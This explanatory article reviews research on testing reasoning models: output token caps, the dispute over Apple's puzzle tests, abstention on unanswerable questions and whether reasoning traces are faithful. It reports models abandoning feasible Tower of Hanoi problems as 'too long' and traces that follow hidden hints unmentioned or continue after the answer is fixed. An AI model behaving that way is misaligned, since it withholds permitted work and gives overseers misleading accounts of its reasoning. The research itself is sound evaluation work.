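Once the cap on output tokens is high enough, raising it further changes little. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to testing, describes one test in which raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another test, with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved no answers and made one worse, while average output rose by only 2.9 tokens.

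How high a token cap must be before it stops mattering depends on the model and the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a cap of 32,768 tokens for eight models. Fewer than 1 percent of runs hit the cap on MATH-500, but the four reasoning models hit it in 7 to 11 percent of runs on AIME.

Some testers publish token counts beside accuracy. *OckBench* (2025), for example, reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 21.5 percent using an average of 116,200 tokens, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 67.5 percent using 26,200. Comparing only their prices per token would make the small model look cheaper than it is. Two developer reports, *Jais 3* and *Mellum2*, discuss looping or unfinished runs. These examples do not show how common such reporting is.

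### Apple's puzzles

Token caps and questions without answers were central to a dispute that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places, and Blocks World.

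The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For each puzzle size, the researchers analysed 25 responses per model, mostly at temperature 1, with Claude and DeepSeek limited to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the solution wrong.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. As the puzzles grew, the models first wrote longer traces, then shorter ones near the point of collapse, although the traces were mostly far below the length cap. The shortening was greatest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that there is a limit to how well reasoning effort scales with difficulty. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference in the two puzzles where they tried it.

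The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, that systems that fail at an eight-level Tower of Hanoi will not "solve physics". The researcher Lawrence Chan replied in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. The Decoder quotes Chan asking why anyone should judge a language model without the tools chatbots already have. Shojaee and colleagues answered that tools would hide whether the model itself can carry out the steps. Their set-up is the relevant one for a self-directed loop, which by definition has no tools.

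### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short paper written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors, but its arguments can still be checked.

One objection was that long solutions might not fit under the token cap. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens, which fits, but a list for 13 disks takes 82,000, which does not. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and most models had already collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early, citing an output in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long".

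The River Crossing argument was stronger. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, and mathematicians had already proved that these have no solution. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower and reported very high accuracy, though with too few trials for firm statistics. Writing this program requires only a well-known recursive rule. A computer then works out the position after each move, which the model had to do itself in Apple's test. The result therefore shows that models know the method, but not that they can carry it out themselves.

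Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs, explaining that the larger crossings need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle. They pointed out that models typically made their first mistake long before running out of space, near move 40 of 255 with eight disks. River Crossing accuracy had also mostly collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. To rule out unlucky sampling, they reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It failed at eight disks, where its accuracy with sampling had been 18.2 percent.

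Some of the steep drop in Tower of Hanoi scores comes from the scoring rule, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and a single wrong move fails the whole puzzle. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right, with independent errors, would solve 73 percent of five-disk towers, 28 percent of seven-disk towers and 8 percent of eight-disk towers. This looks like a collapse even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

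Claude's accuracy per move must have fallen as the tower grew, though, because the reported failures do not fit a constant error rate. An error rate of one in 40 moves would spoil more than half of all five-disk solutions, but Claude solved those almost every time.

### What later tests settled

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the current position. Responses could be short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which is good evidence that output length was not the only obstacle. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled with as few as four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

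The River Crossing results were very different. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, because few sequences of moves solve them. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of why models stop. The study gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, whose solutions all fit within the models' output limits. A panel of language models read the traces and separated failures in which the tested model gave up, saying the task was too long, from those in which it tried and made mistakes.

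| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top were also the main ones in Apple's tests, and both refused nearly all of the hardest problems. Stopping too early therefore probably explains much of the drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw. Refusals and real errors had both been scored as zero.

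But a model that gives up might have failed even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct traces without such complaints, using only even numbers of disks. On seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63 to 34 percent, but accuracy rose only from one problem in 30 to two (3.3 to 6.7 percent), so the model still failed most of the problems it no longer gave up on. On a different task, finding the shortest path through a five-by-five grid, accuracy rose from 3.3 to 30 percent.

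They also found that models that complained overestimated their token use by about 24 percent, while the others underestimated it by 19 percent. The models gave these estimates after finishing, so a wrong estimate may not be what made them stop.

Other tests show that effort does not always fall near the limit of a model's ability. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 percent on the easiest puzzles to 5.7 percent on the hardest, while the average trace lengths of the models tested rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 stayed almost perfectly accurate on some simple problems as they grew, and that its token use increased in proportion to their size. Whether effort falls appears to depend on the model and the task.

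Stronger models now fail at higher levels of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most other models began to fail at level 3. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, and no model solved level 5 of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. Stronger models have appeared since, so these limits are probably out of date.

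Their scoring separates two kinds of failure instead of giving both a zero. A complete answer that breaks a rule counts as "fail", and a response without a complete, readable answer counts as "collapse". But "collapse" still includes both runs that hit the cap and runs in which the model gave up.

### Questions without an answer

The impossible crossings are an accidental example of a useful kind of test, in which the problem has no answer and the model should stop and say so. Another example is "A box holds 17 bags of apples. How many apples are there?", which leaves out the number of apples per bag.

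Abstaining never improves a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, because it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. But such penalties can also encourage endless reasoning, as with the training rewards discussed earlier.

Training models to reason appears to make them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the versions they were trained from, and the reasoning models recognised fewer unanswerable questions. Their traces included doubts, but they still gave definite answers. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds of model.

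*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same loss in seven reasoning models. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though no amount of reasoning could produce the missing information.

If a test had only unanswerable questions, a model that always declines would get a perfect score. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) therefore reports how often the model abstains correctly, how often it gives the right reason, and how often it still answers the answerable questions correctly. The reason matters because a model might decline the apple question on the grounds that it is too long to work out.

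### No answer key for the steps

Caps and refusals are fairly easy to record. Judging the steps is harder because the model defines them itself. It might calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 in one trace and as 425 − 17 in another. Both are correct, but a grader using a reference solution that listed only the first would mark the second wrong.

A simulator avoids this problem in puzzles, because it can check any legal move. *LEAD* (2026) has models write each move in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping along with the resulting position. A program can then distinguish a bad move from a good move whose result the model predicted incorrectly. *EnvSimBench* uses the same kind of check, but no such program exists for most questions.

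Even a perfect check of the written steps would not show whether they produced the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this with artificial grade-school problems whose traces a program can check. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, but they still correctly answered 82 percent of problems that resembled their training problems. Useful work may still have taken place inside the network, so the experiment shows only that a right answer is poor evidence of a valid trace.

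Wrong answers can be just as unconnected to the reasoning in their traces. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them, or 62 percent, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some traces contained no arithmetic, and in others the model endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting.

Models also often settle on an answer before they write it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked signs of the final answer inside nine open models and found that many reasoning traces continued after the answer was fixed. The prefix test can show that a model would give the right answer early, but not which parts of the text it used.

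### Changing a step to see what happens

An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the trace. Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 contains the correct partial products, 340 and 68. The experimenter changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. An answer of 418 suggests that the model used the written number, while 408 suggests that it relied on something else or noticed the error.

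*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends such interventions and distinguishes two properties. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model used, and valid if its reasoning is correct. The altered trace that leads to 418 is faithful but invalid.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer without the question. It is necessary if the model needs it to reach the answer. A tidy calculation written after the model has found the answer, 408, would be sufficient but not necessary.

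Another way to test faithfulness is to put a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models often followed such hints without mentioning them in their traces. Other research it cites found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to solve the task. A trace that works through a long multiplication is therefore probably a better guide to what the model did than one that justifies an easy choice.

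### What testers could report now

The costs differ widely. The table estimates them for the second model in the opening example, which used 1,280,000 tokens on 100 problems and hit the cap on 20 of them.

| Measure | What it reveals | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run, separately for right, wrong and unfinished runs | Where the effort goes | None |
| Share of runs that hit the cap, for each benchmark | How far the cap may limit the score | None |
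| Search for repeated text in unfinished runs | Which runs are probably loops | None |
| Forced answers at 16 points in each trace | Accuracy at smaller budgets, and right answers the model later dropped | About 80,000 |
| 20 unanswerable questions | Whether the model stops and says so | About 160,000 |
| Continuing the 20 unfinished runs to 64,000 tokens | Whether more room would help | Up to 640,000 |
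| Changing ten results in each of the 80 solved traces | Whether answers depend on the written results | About 3,200,000 |

The first three measures need only the saved responses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also recommends logging reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately.

The forced answers follow the method of *LLM Complexity* (2026), which cuts a single trace at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The estimate assumes 50 tokens per answer and does not count rereading each part of the trace. Using one trace for all budgets removes the random differences between separate runs. A forced answer still differs from what a model would write if it knew its budget in advance.

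The estimate for unanswerable questions assumes 8,000 tokens each. The human work costs more, because someone has to write the questions and check that they have no answer.

Changing the written results takes the most compute because the model has to finish each altered trace. If the changes are spread evenly over an 8,000-token trace, the continuations average about 4,000 tokens. The test also requires the full trace. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, some providers show outsiders only a paraphrase. Only the developer can run the test on those models.
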